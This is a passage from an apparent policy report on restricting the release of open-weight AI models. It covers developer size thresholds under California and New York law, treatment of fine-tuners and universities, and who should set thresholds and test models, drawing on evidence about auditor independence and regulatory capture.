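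California's law exempts smaller frontier developers from only some of its requirements. They must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including the languages it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers.

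The act defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. A small open developer must therefore disclose which languages its model supports, but it doesn't have to say whether anyone tested the model's ability to help make a chemical weapon. A release restriction should require less routine disclosure from small developers but subject their models to the same test as large developers' models.

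In the act's findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But they acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which might require another law.

The gap had also widened during negotiations. The revenue cut-off rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators also removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue meets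 both criteria fairly well, which helps explain its appeal, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

So far the revenue cut-off may have made little difference. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 FLOP, all from OpenAI and xAI. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so there were probably more. As training gets cheaper, start-ups will cross the compute threshold, and the revenue cut-off will then determine which of them have to assess their models for catastrophic risk.

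A Michigan bill would reach cheaper models by covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million in total over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, a model whose final training supposedly cost about $6 million. The $100 million threshold would still exempt a start-up that made one dangerous model cheaply by building on someone else's.

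### Affiliates, fine-tuners and universities

Any size cut-off needs an affiliate clause, or a large company could move its AI work into a small subsidiary. California counts the revenue of any entity that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. The definition sets no ownership percentage, so if a cloud company owns 30% of a start-up and supplies all its chips, lawyers could dispute whether that amounts to control.

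A release restriction could avoid some of this by also counting toward a developer's size any company that supplied, say, a quarter of the training compute or is entitled to a share of the model's revenue. That would treat some real start-ups with a powerful backer as large. But if the only benefit of being small is a lower fee, this error costs the start-up money and doesn't put the public at risk.

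Companies that adapt other people's models need different treatment. Under the amended RAISE Act, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California defines a frontier developer by how much computing the company itself used for training. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^24 therefore appears to fall outside California's law, whatever it trains the model to do.

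Covering only some fine-tuners is sensible for disclosure duties, since a rule that covered all of them would reach thousands of small companies. In a release restriction, the same limit would let someone take a model that passed its test, train it heavily on exploits and publish a version that would fail.

The budget for the original test could be a better limit. If testers spent $1 million trying to make the model dangerous through fine-tuning, officials already know roughly what a start-up could do with $50,000. They could let anyone publish adapted versions made for less than the testers' budget and require a new test for versions that cost more. The exemption should lapse if an adapted version beats the best downloadable models on a hacking or biology benchmark, because its developer may have found a cheaper method than the testers did.

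Universities routinely publish research, and few have money for lawyers. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. California's law has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

A university's weights are as easy to misuse as a company's, and a blanket exemption for universities would tempt companies to release risky models through a university partner. A narrower exemption could let researchers share a restricted model among themselves for study. California's definition of deployment already excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A university that wanted to post dangerous weights publicly would still need to pass the test, though it shouldn't have to pay for it.

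### How firms respond to size cut-offs and fixed costs

In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen examined data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and unusually few just above.

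Garicano and his colleagues estimated the cost of the rules from the profit that owners give up when they stop hiring at 49 employees. The more profit owners give up to avoid the rules, the more expensive the rules must be. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main estimate, the rules cost France 3.4% of GDP, because productive firms stayed too small and wages didn't fall enough to offset the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss was much smaller. Small firms gained most, since they were exempt and could hire more cheaply, while workers lost most.

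A growing AI developer is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a $3 million bill. The French rules also impose costs for as long as a firm stays above 50 employees, and economists could detect the effect only because France has many firms near that line. Perhaps a few dozen companies train frontier models, too few for anyone to detect a similar pattern. The French case still shows that firms adjust the quantity that a cut-off measures.

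An AI developer could get around a revenue cut-off by timing its releases. California's cut-off uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 won't count as large until January 2028. If only large developers had to pass a release test, that company would have a strong reason to publish its most powerful model before then.

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows what can happen when small firms get little relief. It applies to firms of almost every size, though some are exempt from certain record-keeping rules. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied its effects by recording which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began in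 May 2018.

A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites dropped smaller vendors more readily than the biggest ones. Market concentration, which Johnson and his colleagues measured as the sum of the vendors' squared market shares, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

Something similar could happen with open-weight models. A hospital that is unsure whether a start-up's model complies with a new rule may choose a big company's model, even if the start-up has complied. Subsidizing the start-up's testing wouldn't fully fix that, but a public list of models that had passed testing would help.

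The GDPR result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have cut vendors in a rush and then added them back once they understood the law. Unlike the GDPR, a release restriction can keep a product off the market altogether, so its effect on competition might last longer, but the GDPR study can't show whether it would.

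### When a rule changes the decision to publish

A formal model can help explain why the same charge changes one developer's release decision but not another's. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, presented at NeurIPS) studies rules that give legal benefits to open models, as the EU's exemption does.

The game has two players, a "generalist" that has built a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that might fine-tune it for a particular use. A regulator first announces how open a model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as open, and a penalty for developers that fall short. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to spend on improving it. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but reduces what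 the generalist can charge for access.

The generalist compares keeping the model closed and paying the penalty with opening it just enough to meet the definition. It opens the model only if

p > θ × (δV + B − εV − cV),

where p is the penalty and θ the required openness. V is the final product's performance, which the model treats as its revenue, and B is the performance of the generalist's original model. The generalist's share of revenue is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, and its hosting cost is c. Opening the model costs the generalist some of its revenue and the work of preparing the release, which is harder for a better model. In return it gains reputation and saves on hosting.

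This example assumes, for simplicity, that fine-tuning adds nothing and the companies always split revenue equally. The product earns 100, so the generalist receives 50. It spends 5 on hosting and keeps 45. Preparing a fully open release would cost 100 and bring reputational benefits worth 15. If the law requires openness of 0.2, complying leaves the generalist with 19.

- With a penalty of 10, it stays closed and keeps 35. The rule has cost it money without making anything more open.
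- With a penalty of 30, staying closed would leave only 15, so it opens the model.
- If the law requires openness of 0.5 and the penalty is 50, it loses money either way and withdraws the model.

In the full version, where the companies can renegotiate, Qiu and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on how good the original model is. If it is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model and there is more revenue to share. If it is stronger, a rule can still shift value from the generalist to the specialist, but the owner of a very good closed model may pay the penalty, in which case a stricter definition of openness achieves nothing.

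A release restriction makes it more expensive for developers to publish their models' weights. If complying costs $3 million, a large developer that expects to gain $50 million from publishing will go ahead, but a start-up that expects to gain $2 million will keep its model closed, even if the model is harmless. A fixed cost therefore deters the developers with the least to gain, who tend to be small, whether or not their models are dangerous.

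The definition of openness matters too. In the model, a generalist that opens because of the penalty goes exactly as far as the definition requires. Under a release restriction, developers would stop just short of whatever counts as publishing, perhaps by licensing the weights to several hundred paying customers. California's definition of deployment would cover that, since it includes giving a third party a model to copy.

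Qiu and colleagues leave out rival generalists and assume that openness is generally beneficial, so their model can't show whether a restriction protects an incumbent or prevents any harm. They leave competition between several firms and safety risks to future work. Their formula can help work out which way a charge pushes a developer, but nobody should use it to set the amount.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

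Some of these problems come from trying to define a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies at the frontier rather than models. Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. It would include well-funded start-ups that a revenue test misses and exempt most small companies.

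Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company's characteristics change more slowly than its models do. A regulator that set rules for companies instead of models wouldn't need to decide whether failed training runs count towards a threshold, or when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one. It could also deal with dangers that a test of one model would miss, such as a lax company letting a foreign state steal its training methods. Companies could try to escape the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

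They also object to applying a regime only once a model shows dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. That is a good argument against relying on developers' own findings to trigger a release test. A regime can instead use compute or a public benchmark to select models for testing, without asking the developer what it has found.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products can become unsafe overnight if the bank fails, so regulators watch the bank. A drug maker's later conduct doesn't usually make the drugs it has already shipped more dangerous, so regulators approve each drug. By that reasoning, published weights are much closer to drugs, because once thousands of people hold copies, better management at the developer can't make those copies safer. Firm-level rules suit hosted models better than open ones, because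 the developer of a hosted model can still monitor users and change safeguards.

The proposal also does not cover the most important case here. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people build weapons, and that they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure, and doubt that controls on using or possessing models would work for long without international coordination.

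Research spending is still a useful trigger for duties that concern how a company behaves, such as security against theft, internal reporting and regular dealings with the regulator. A drafter could apply those duties only to companies whose research spending exceeds a threshold, and base the release test on the model itself, regardless of what its developer spends.

### Helping small developers pass the test

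Once the drafter has separated the duties in this way, it is fairly safe to exempt small developers from most of them. They can skip annual plans, quarterly reports and outside audits of their internal procedures. A small developer whose model is selected for testing should hand over the weights and a short description, and wait for the result before publishing. Most start-ups' models will be too weak to be selected.

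Each developer could pay a share of the $3 million cost in proportion to its revenue, with the full amount due at $500 million in revenue. This would avoid a sudden jump in cost at a revenue threshold.

| Annual revenue | Cost if only firms above $500 million pay | Cost on a sliding scale | Sliding-scale cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0 | $120,000 | 0.6% |
| $250 million | $0 | $1.5 million | 0.6% |
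| $499 million | $0 | $2.99 million | 0.6% |
| $501 million | $3 million | $3 million | 0.6% |
| $20 billion | $3 million | $3 million | 0.015% |

Under the cliff, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million pays $3 million more in fees. On the sliding scale, it pays only $6,000 more. The scale caps a small company's burden at a level that is unlikely to change whether it publishes, although the largest company still pays a much smaller share of its revenue. To keep well-funded start-ups from paying almost nothing, the fee could be based on research spending whenever that is higher than revenue.

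If ten developers, each with $20 million in revenue, need one test apiece in a year, others have to cover $28.8 million of the cost. New York already makes large frontier developers pay assessments towards the cost of the office that oversees its law, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. A release restriction could fund small developers' tests with a similar levy.

An agency funded by a levy on the leading firms may listen to them more. Setting the levy by a formula in the statute would help, because no company could then threaten to withhold it in a dispute. General taxation would avoid the problem, but a legislature can cut that funding in any budget. SB 53 likewise provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to support safety testing, but that part of the act takes effect only if legislators appropriate the money.

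Phasing in the release test for small developers is less useful. An early version of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and Illinois gives large developers until 2028. Delaying an audit does little harm, because an auditor can still find the problem a year later. But delaying the release test would let small developers publish dangerous models that nobody could recall. If there aren't enough testers at first, the agency should test only the models likely to be most dangerous.

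Even when testing is free, small developers have to wait for the results. A start-up with 40 employees who each cost $20,000 a month spends $3.2 million on staff during a four-month test, more than the test costs to run. If its only product is the model under review, it may run out of money before it gets an answer, whereas a large company can sell its other models in the meantime. The agency can reduce this harm at no extra cost by testing small developers' models first.

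## Who sets the thresholds and tests the models

A release restriction creates four jobs. The first is setting the threshold, such as a model succeeding in a fifth of its attacks on a simulated hospital network. The second is testing the model. The third is deciding whether the developer may publish it, which includes judging whether an equally capable model is already available. The fourth is hearing the developer's appeal.

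### Why one body shouldn't do all four

Suppose one agency sets the thresholds, runs the tests and hears the appeals, and a start-up's model succeeds in 17 of 100 test attacks, just under the threshold. An official who wants to stop the release can order more tests with a better-funded attacker, treat the result as inconclusive, or lower the threshold to 15%. The official may be worried about harm to hospitals, and may also have spent the past year in meetings with the start-up's largest competitor. Nobody outside the agency could tell which of these influenced the decision. An agency eager to promote its national industry could also use these powers to raise the threshold just before a favoured company's release.

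Appeals most need a separate body, because few officials readily overturn their own decisions. Testing should also be separate from deciding on releases, because testers who expect the blame for a bad release have a reason to keep testing until they find something. One agency can more safely both set the threshold and decide on releases, provided it publishes the threshold before it sees any test results.

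Dividing these roles among separate bodies takes time. If a tester, a regulator and an appeal body each take two months, the developer waits six months, which is hardest on a start-up with no other product to sell. The statute should therefore set a deadline for each step and specify what happens if a body misses it.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests partly splitting the work between two United States agencies. BIS, the export-control bureau, would receive reports about dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and CAISI would do the technical evaluation. The proposal covers systems that laboratories use internally, not published models. Mehta calls the assignment a hypothesis, since neither agency can currently require AI incident reports.

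### Government candidates

A ministry can act fastest. The Commerce Department needed only a directive to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Taxpayers fund a ministry, its head answers to the president or prime minister, and it often has to borrow technical expertise from other agencies or from the companies it regulates. US law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a developer would have few ways to challenge such a directive. A ministry that also promotes exports has an interest in its own country's firms doing well.

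A statutory regulator gets its powers and duties from the legislature and is more independent of the government of the day. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the president nominates five commissioners, the Senate confirms them for fixed terms, and fees from licence holders cover most of the budget. Fixed terms do not always protect commissioners. President Trump dismissed one in June 2025 before his term ended. A statutory regulator for AI models would build up its own technical staff over several years.

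*SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testing would be mandatory for models above a compute threshold, and the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. A regulator could reverse the release of a hosted model but not an open one, so it could allow a closed model's release and monitor the results, while an open model would have to satisfy it fully in advance. The difference in risk may justify treating open models more strictly, but doing so would also benefit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

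Technical institutes are better suited to testing models than to setting thresholds. AISI belongs to the British government's science and technology department, which funds it and appoints its leaders, and it has hired researchers from AI companies and universities. It has no power to stop a release. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and relies on voluntary agreements. According to CSIS, it already had pre-release agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. All five sell closed models. CAISI can test open-weight models after release, but its early information about new capabilities comes mainly from companies that compete with open developers.

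The EU gives some of this work to a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The European Commission selects the members, mostly academic and technical specialists, and pays for the panel from public funds. In 2025 it sought 60 members for renewable two-year terms. The panel can warn the Commission's AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk, and the Commission then decides whether to designate it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider or go to the EU's courts. This separates advice from decision and appeal fairly well, but the Commission still chooses the advisers, sets the threshold and makes the decision.

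### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, doubts that government should do most of this work. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes several competing private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

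One of Ball's two arguments against a central regulator is political. Officials know less than the companies they regulate, so they tend to defer to them, often without any corruption. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies also stand to lose from AI, and a single regulator would give them all one place to lobby for slowing it down. Ball asks why regulation should be a monopoly when Americans distrust monopolies nearly everywhere else.

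The other part is about competence. Governments adopt new technology slowly, and Congress has kept BIS short of money and modern computer systems even though its chip controls have support in both parties. Ball thinks philanthropists would fund private bodies generously. Companies might also share sensitive safety information more freely with a private body than with an agency that could use it against them. Ball cites the Frontier Model Forum, which already helps leading companies share such information. But the forum is an industry group, and a start-up that published weights might not consider it a neutral judge.

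When regulators compete, developers can shop for the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. If the government found that a private body had been too lax, it could withdraw that body's authorisation and make the developer fix a hosted model, but if the weights had been published, people would already have copies.

The framework also fits open developers badly. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring usage, which he acknowledges open developers often can't do. He says it's unclear how this will be resolved and leaves it to the future regime. If a private body made monitoring a condition of certification, only closed developers would get legal protection, which would penalize open release even if no law restricted it.

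### What California enacted

An early version of California's SB 813 was close to Ball's idea. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he published his framework, though he wrote that the views were his own.

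By June 2026 the bill had dropped the legal presumption and would create a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The seats would go to the Attorney General, the head of the state accountancy board, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, one business with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The governor was to fill five seats, but after the advocacy group Encode objected to giving one branch so much control, the bill's author agreed to give legislative leaders two of the appointments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for everything from medicine to transport.

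Legislators then dropped the commission as well, though some summaries of the law still describe it. The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), became law on 9 September. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The company under assessment may pay the auditor a reasonable market rate but can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must be free of the company's control and must report each year any changes in its funding.

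Developers don't have to use these auditors. The law explicitly allows them to deploy a model without an audit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law the first of its kind on AI safety in the nation and describes the framework as voluntary. Developers lost their main reason to volunteer when the presumption of reasonable care was dropped.

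The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone conducting an AI audit needed to comply with state law must register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Auditors can't assess systems they helped design. They also can't assign someone to an audit who had a significant role in the same subject at the audited company during the previous 12 months.

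An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating a salary with the company days later. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting these independence requirements.

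A release restriction could borrow a list of possible testers from these laws, but it would still need others to set the threshold, make the decision and hear appeals. Even the testing is uncertain, because both laws define a covered audit as a check on a company's controls and processes, which may not include running 100 simulated attacks with a model's weights.

Registration could also leave only a few auditors in the market. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If only ten auditors registered and the fees recovered the full estimated cost, each would owe $500,000 to $1 million a year. Large accounting firms could afford that more easily than a small team of security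 researchers.

| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Where its expertise comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Taxpayers | President or prime minister | Other agencies and the companies themselves |
| Statutory regulator | Taxpayers or licence fees | Executive, often with the legislature's consent | Its own staff, built up over years |
| AISI | UK taxpayers | Government department | Researchers hired from companies and universities |
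| CAISI | US taxpayers | Commerce Department | Government scientists, outside hires and agreements with developers |
| EU scientific panel | Public funds | European Commission | Independent academic and technical experts |
| Ball's private bodies | Private funds, probably including philanthropy | Each body chooses its own staff, under government authorisation | Specialists hired on the open market |
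| Auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the company being assessed | The company chooses from designated or registered auditors | Audit firms, technical specialists and academic institutions |

### How AI companies influence policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about capture that led to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals. These outcomes are closer to corrosive capture than to the entry barriers that opponents of release restrictions fear.

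The channels they named most often were:

| Channel | Interviews mentioning it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, when officials defer to prestigious firms | 7 |
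| Media capture | 7 |

These figures count what experts said in 17 interviews, which can't show how much influence each channel has. The study also predates the 2026 dispute over open weights. Still, several of the channels operate long before an official decides about any particular model. A company that persuades officials to worry about hacking instead of fraud has influenced which models they will test. One that controls the best data on hacking has some influence over the threshold. Rules against gifts or secret meetings wouldn't prevent either kind of influence.

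*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), an older study that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) also cites, looked for signs of influence in more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other groups wanted. This may be because businesses wrote better comments, which would be a reason to help other groups improve theirs.

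### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what makes testers honest comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants.

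They randomly selected 233 plants for a new audit system and left the others on the old one. The regulator assigned each selected plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Soon after the audits, independent technical staff measured the same pollutants again at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these re-checks.

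Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but re-measurement showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants making most of the cuts.

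A lottery decided which plants got the new system, so the difference almost certainly came from the changes and not from the kind of plant that volunteered. But the trial tested the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without re-checks. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a model's ability to hack a hospital, because two honest teams might fine-tune the same model with different skill and get different scores.

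In Gujarat, the auditors' mistakes favoured the plants that paid them. An auditor of open-weight models might instead favour the developer's closed competitors, which could hire it for larger jobs, and report a harmless model as dangerous. Re-checks therefore need to cover models that fail as well as those that pass. The trial didn't examine this kind of bias, though the same methods should make it harder to hide.

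### Boeing's delegated certification

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees certify some of their companies' work, because it couldn't hire enough engineers to check every part. Under a system it introduced in the 2000s, Boeing selected and managed the employees who acted for the agency. One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, faulty data from one sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

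*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Transportation Committee report, describes a 2012 simulator session with a Boeing test pilot. When MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated unexpectedly, the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the situation catastrophic. Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees with this authority who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

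The FAA's own staff weren't a reliable safeguard either, because managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees to whom manufacturers gave these roles and strengthened protections against interference.

The failure came from giving one company control over who checked its aircraft, their daily work and their careers. Delegation alone doesn't explain it, since airliners became very safe during decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work. A release regime that accepted a developer's own test results, even thorough ones such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, would give the developer the same control over its testers. The developer's tests should inform the official test but not replace it.

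### Paying and assigning testers

A private tester can lose money by reporting honestly, even when everyone means well. Suppose a testing company makes $300,000 profit on each test and expects to test ten more models from the same developer. If the developer switches testers after a failed test, the company loses $3 million in future profit by reporting the failure. It would not face that loss if the regulator assigned testers and paid them from a pool.

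Re-checking test results makes falsifying them expensive. If the agency repeats one test in five and withdraws a registration worth $5 million whenever it finds a false report, falsifying a result costs $1 million on average, assuming the re-check catches it. With 30 tests a year at $2 million each, six re-checks would raise the annual cost of testing from $60 million to $72 million.

Because honest teams can disagree, one discrepancy shouldn't end a company's registration. If two honest teams' scores typically differ by ten points in either direction, an average gap of ten points in the same direction across 16 tests is four times what chance would usually produce. But if the agency repeats six tests a year, split among three testers, it will need eight years to collect 16 comparisons for each. It should repeat about half the tests in the first few years, despite the higher cost.

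Whenever the first tester clears a model close to the threshold, the regulator should re-check the result before the developer publishes the weights. Published weights can't be retrieved, whereas regulators in Gujarat could go back to a plant that had cheated.

Random assignment helps less when there are few testers. If only three laboratories can run the biology tests, and one has worked for the developer and another for its main competitor, only one is left to choose. Government institutes should then run the tests themselves. Pooled funding still helps, because even a sole private tester won't depend on the developer for payment. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic also suggested government money or pooled funding in its 2026 policy framework, to keep evaluators financially independent of developers.

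Money isn't the only form of dependence. Testers also need access, and companies can give friendly ones more of it. Mehta proposes a measure of testing effort that accounts for this:

testing effort = sum of (hours × independence × access).

Mehta multiplies a team's testing hours by two weights, one for its access to the model and one for its independence, each with a maximum of 1. The illustrative access weights are 1 for full access to the model's weights and internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune it, 0.4 for the ordinary interface with higher usage limits, and 0.2 for the ordinary interface without them. A fully independent team that tests for 500 hours gets credit for 100 hours if it has only the ordinary interface, and for all 500 if it has full access. A company's own team with full access and an independence weight of 0.3 would need about 1,670 hours to get credit for 500.

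The numbers are placeholders, and Mehta notes that repeats of the same attacks shouldn't count in full. But the calculation shows why a regulator should require access to the weights, even for a closed reference model. Otherwise an open model would be tested much more thoroughly than the closed model it is compared with.

### Cooling-off periods, seats and dissents

Rules on changing jobs should cover the years after a test as well as the months before it. California dropped its 12-month ban, but a release restriction should include one for people who test models or decide on releases. The ban should cover jobs at the developer and its direct competitors, because a closed developer could offer someone a job as a reward for holding up an open developer's release. AB 1405's specific employment rules cover only the audited company, although its general ban on conflicts of interest might reach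 further.

A long ban on hiring from leading developers would shrink the pool of qualified testers. Suppose 200 people could lead these tests, and 120 of them worked for a leading developer in the past two years. Excluding those 120 would leave 80, and not all of them will want a government salary. A narrower rule could let former employees join if they sell their shares, stay out of decisions about their former employer and its close rivals, and disclose the sales and recusals. The agency could then hire most of the 200.

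Who sits on the body that advises on thresholds also matters, because much influence starts with setting the agenda. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the engineers could all come from closed developers. A seat for a small business, like the one on the abandoned commission, doesn't solve this, because a small company can also keep its weights closed. A release rule should reserve equal numbers of seats for open and closed developers, and additional seats for independent security researchers and for defenders such as hospital technology staff.

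Company representatives should advise on how to run a test but shouldn't vote on the pass mark, since open and closed developers both stand to profit from moving it. Several authorities should each appoint some of the members, as Encode wanted in California, so that the whole group can't be replaced after one election.

Finally, any tester or panel member who disagrees should be able to publish a dissent with the decision, after removing details that would help an attacker. FAA specialists whose managers overruled them had no routine way to do this. Suppose a panel votes five to four to hold back a model. If the public sees only the decision, the science will look settled. If the four dissenters explain that the model did no better than one already online, the developer can cite the dissent in an appeal, and reporters can ask why the majority disagreed. Members might dissent for show, or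 to please a future employer, so the agency should publish their names and interests.

### Whether independence costs expertise

The usual objection is that the people who understand these models best work for the companies that make them. A tester with no industry experience may fine-tune a dangerous model badly and so wrongly clear it. Dickinson argues that regulators without their own expertise turn to the regulated industry for guidance, which makes capture likely. A government could avoid this by building its own expertise.

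Government institutes appear able to test models. Ball, who is sceptical of government regulators, writes that the British and American institutes have by most accounts recruited able staff, despite public pay scales and slow hiring. AISI's comparison of open and closed models on hacking tasks is the kind of work a release rule would need. The comparison doesn't show that an institute could test every candidate model within a few months, especially in biology, where tests may need laboratories and human volunteers.

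A regulator can also use industry's knowledge without giving companies control. Mehta would include laboratory staff in working groups for limited periods and require them to step aside when a report concerns their employer. The agency could hire a company engineer for a year to improve its fine-tuning methods, and have someone else apply them to models from that company's competitors. It could also ask every developer to propose ways of making the tests harder, and publish the proposals.

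Testing expertise doesn't all have to come from the leading firms. Universities and small security companies have learned much of what they know by studying open-weight models. A broad restriction on open weights would make them more dependent on closed developers for access, and after a few years the government would find it harder to hire testers who had never relied on those developers.

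## Making the regulator give public reasons

Independent testers don't help much if an official can ignore their results without explanation. The usual remedy is to require the agency to publish its reasons when it acts, and to let a court check them against the evidence.

### What the notice should contain

Suppose an agency delays the release of a start-up's model for three months. Testers working with a budget like a ransomware gang's got the model to break into a simulated hospital network in 31 of 100 runs, while the best downloadable model succeeded in 12. The table compares two ways of writing the agency's public notice of the decision, using invented figures.

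| Subject | An entry nobody can check | An entry a critic can check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Risks to national security" | Ransomware gangs shutting down hospitals that haven't installed recent fixes |
| Evidence and confidence | "Credible evidence of advanced capability" | 19 points above the best downloadable model, with a 95% interval of 8 to 30 |
| Less restrictive options | "No alternative would be adequate" | Publishing with default safeguards, which testers removed for $4,000; warning hospitals without a hold, which would leave most of them no time to act |
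| Effect on competition | "The agency supports innovation" | About 200 companies would have switched to the model, saving $50,000 a month each, so three closed services keep about $30 million |
| Consultation | "Industry stakeholders" | Every outsider who discussed the model with officials, with dates and commercial interests |

Officials could use the wording in the middle column in any notice, but the last column commits them to facts that the start-up can dispute, for example by showing that most hospitals have already installed the fixes.

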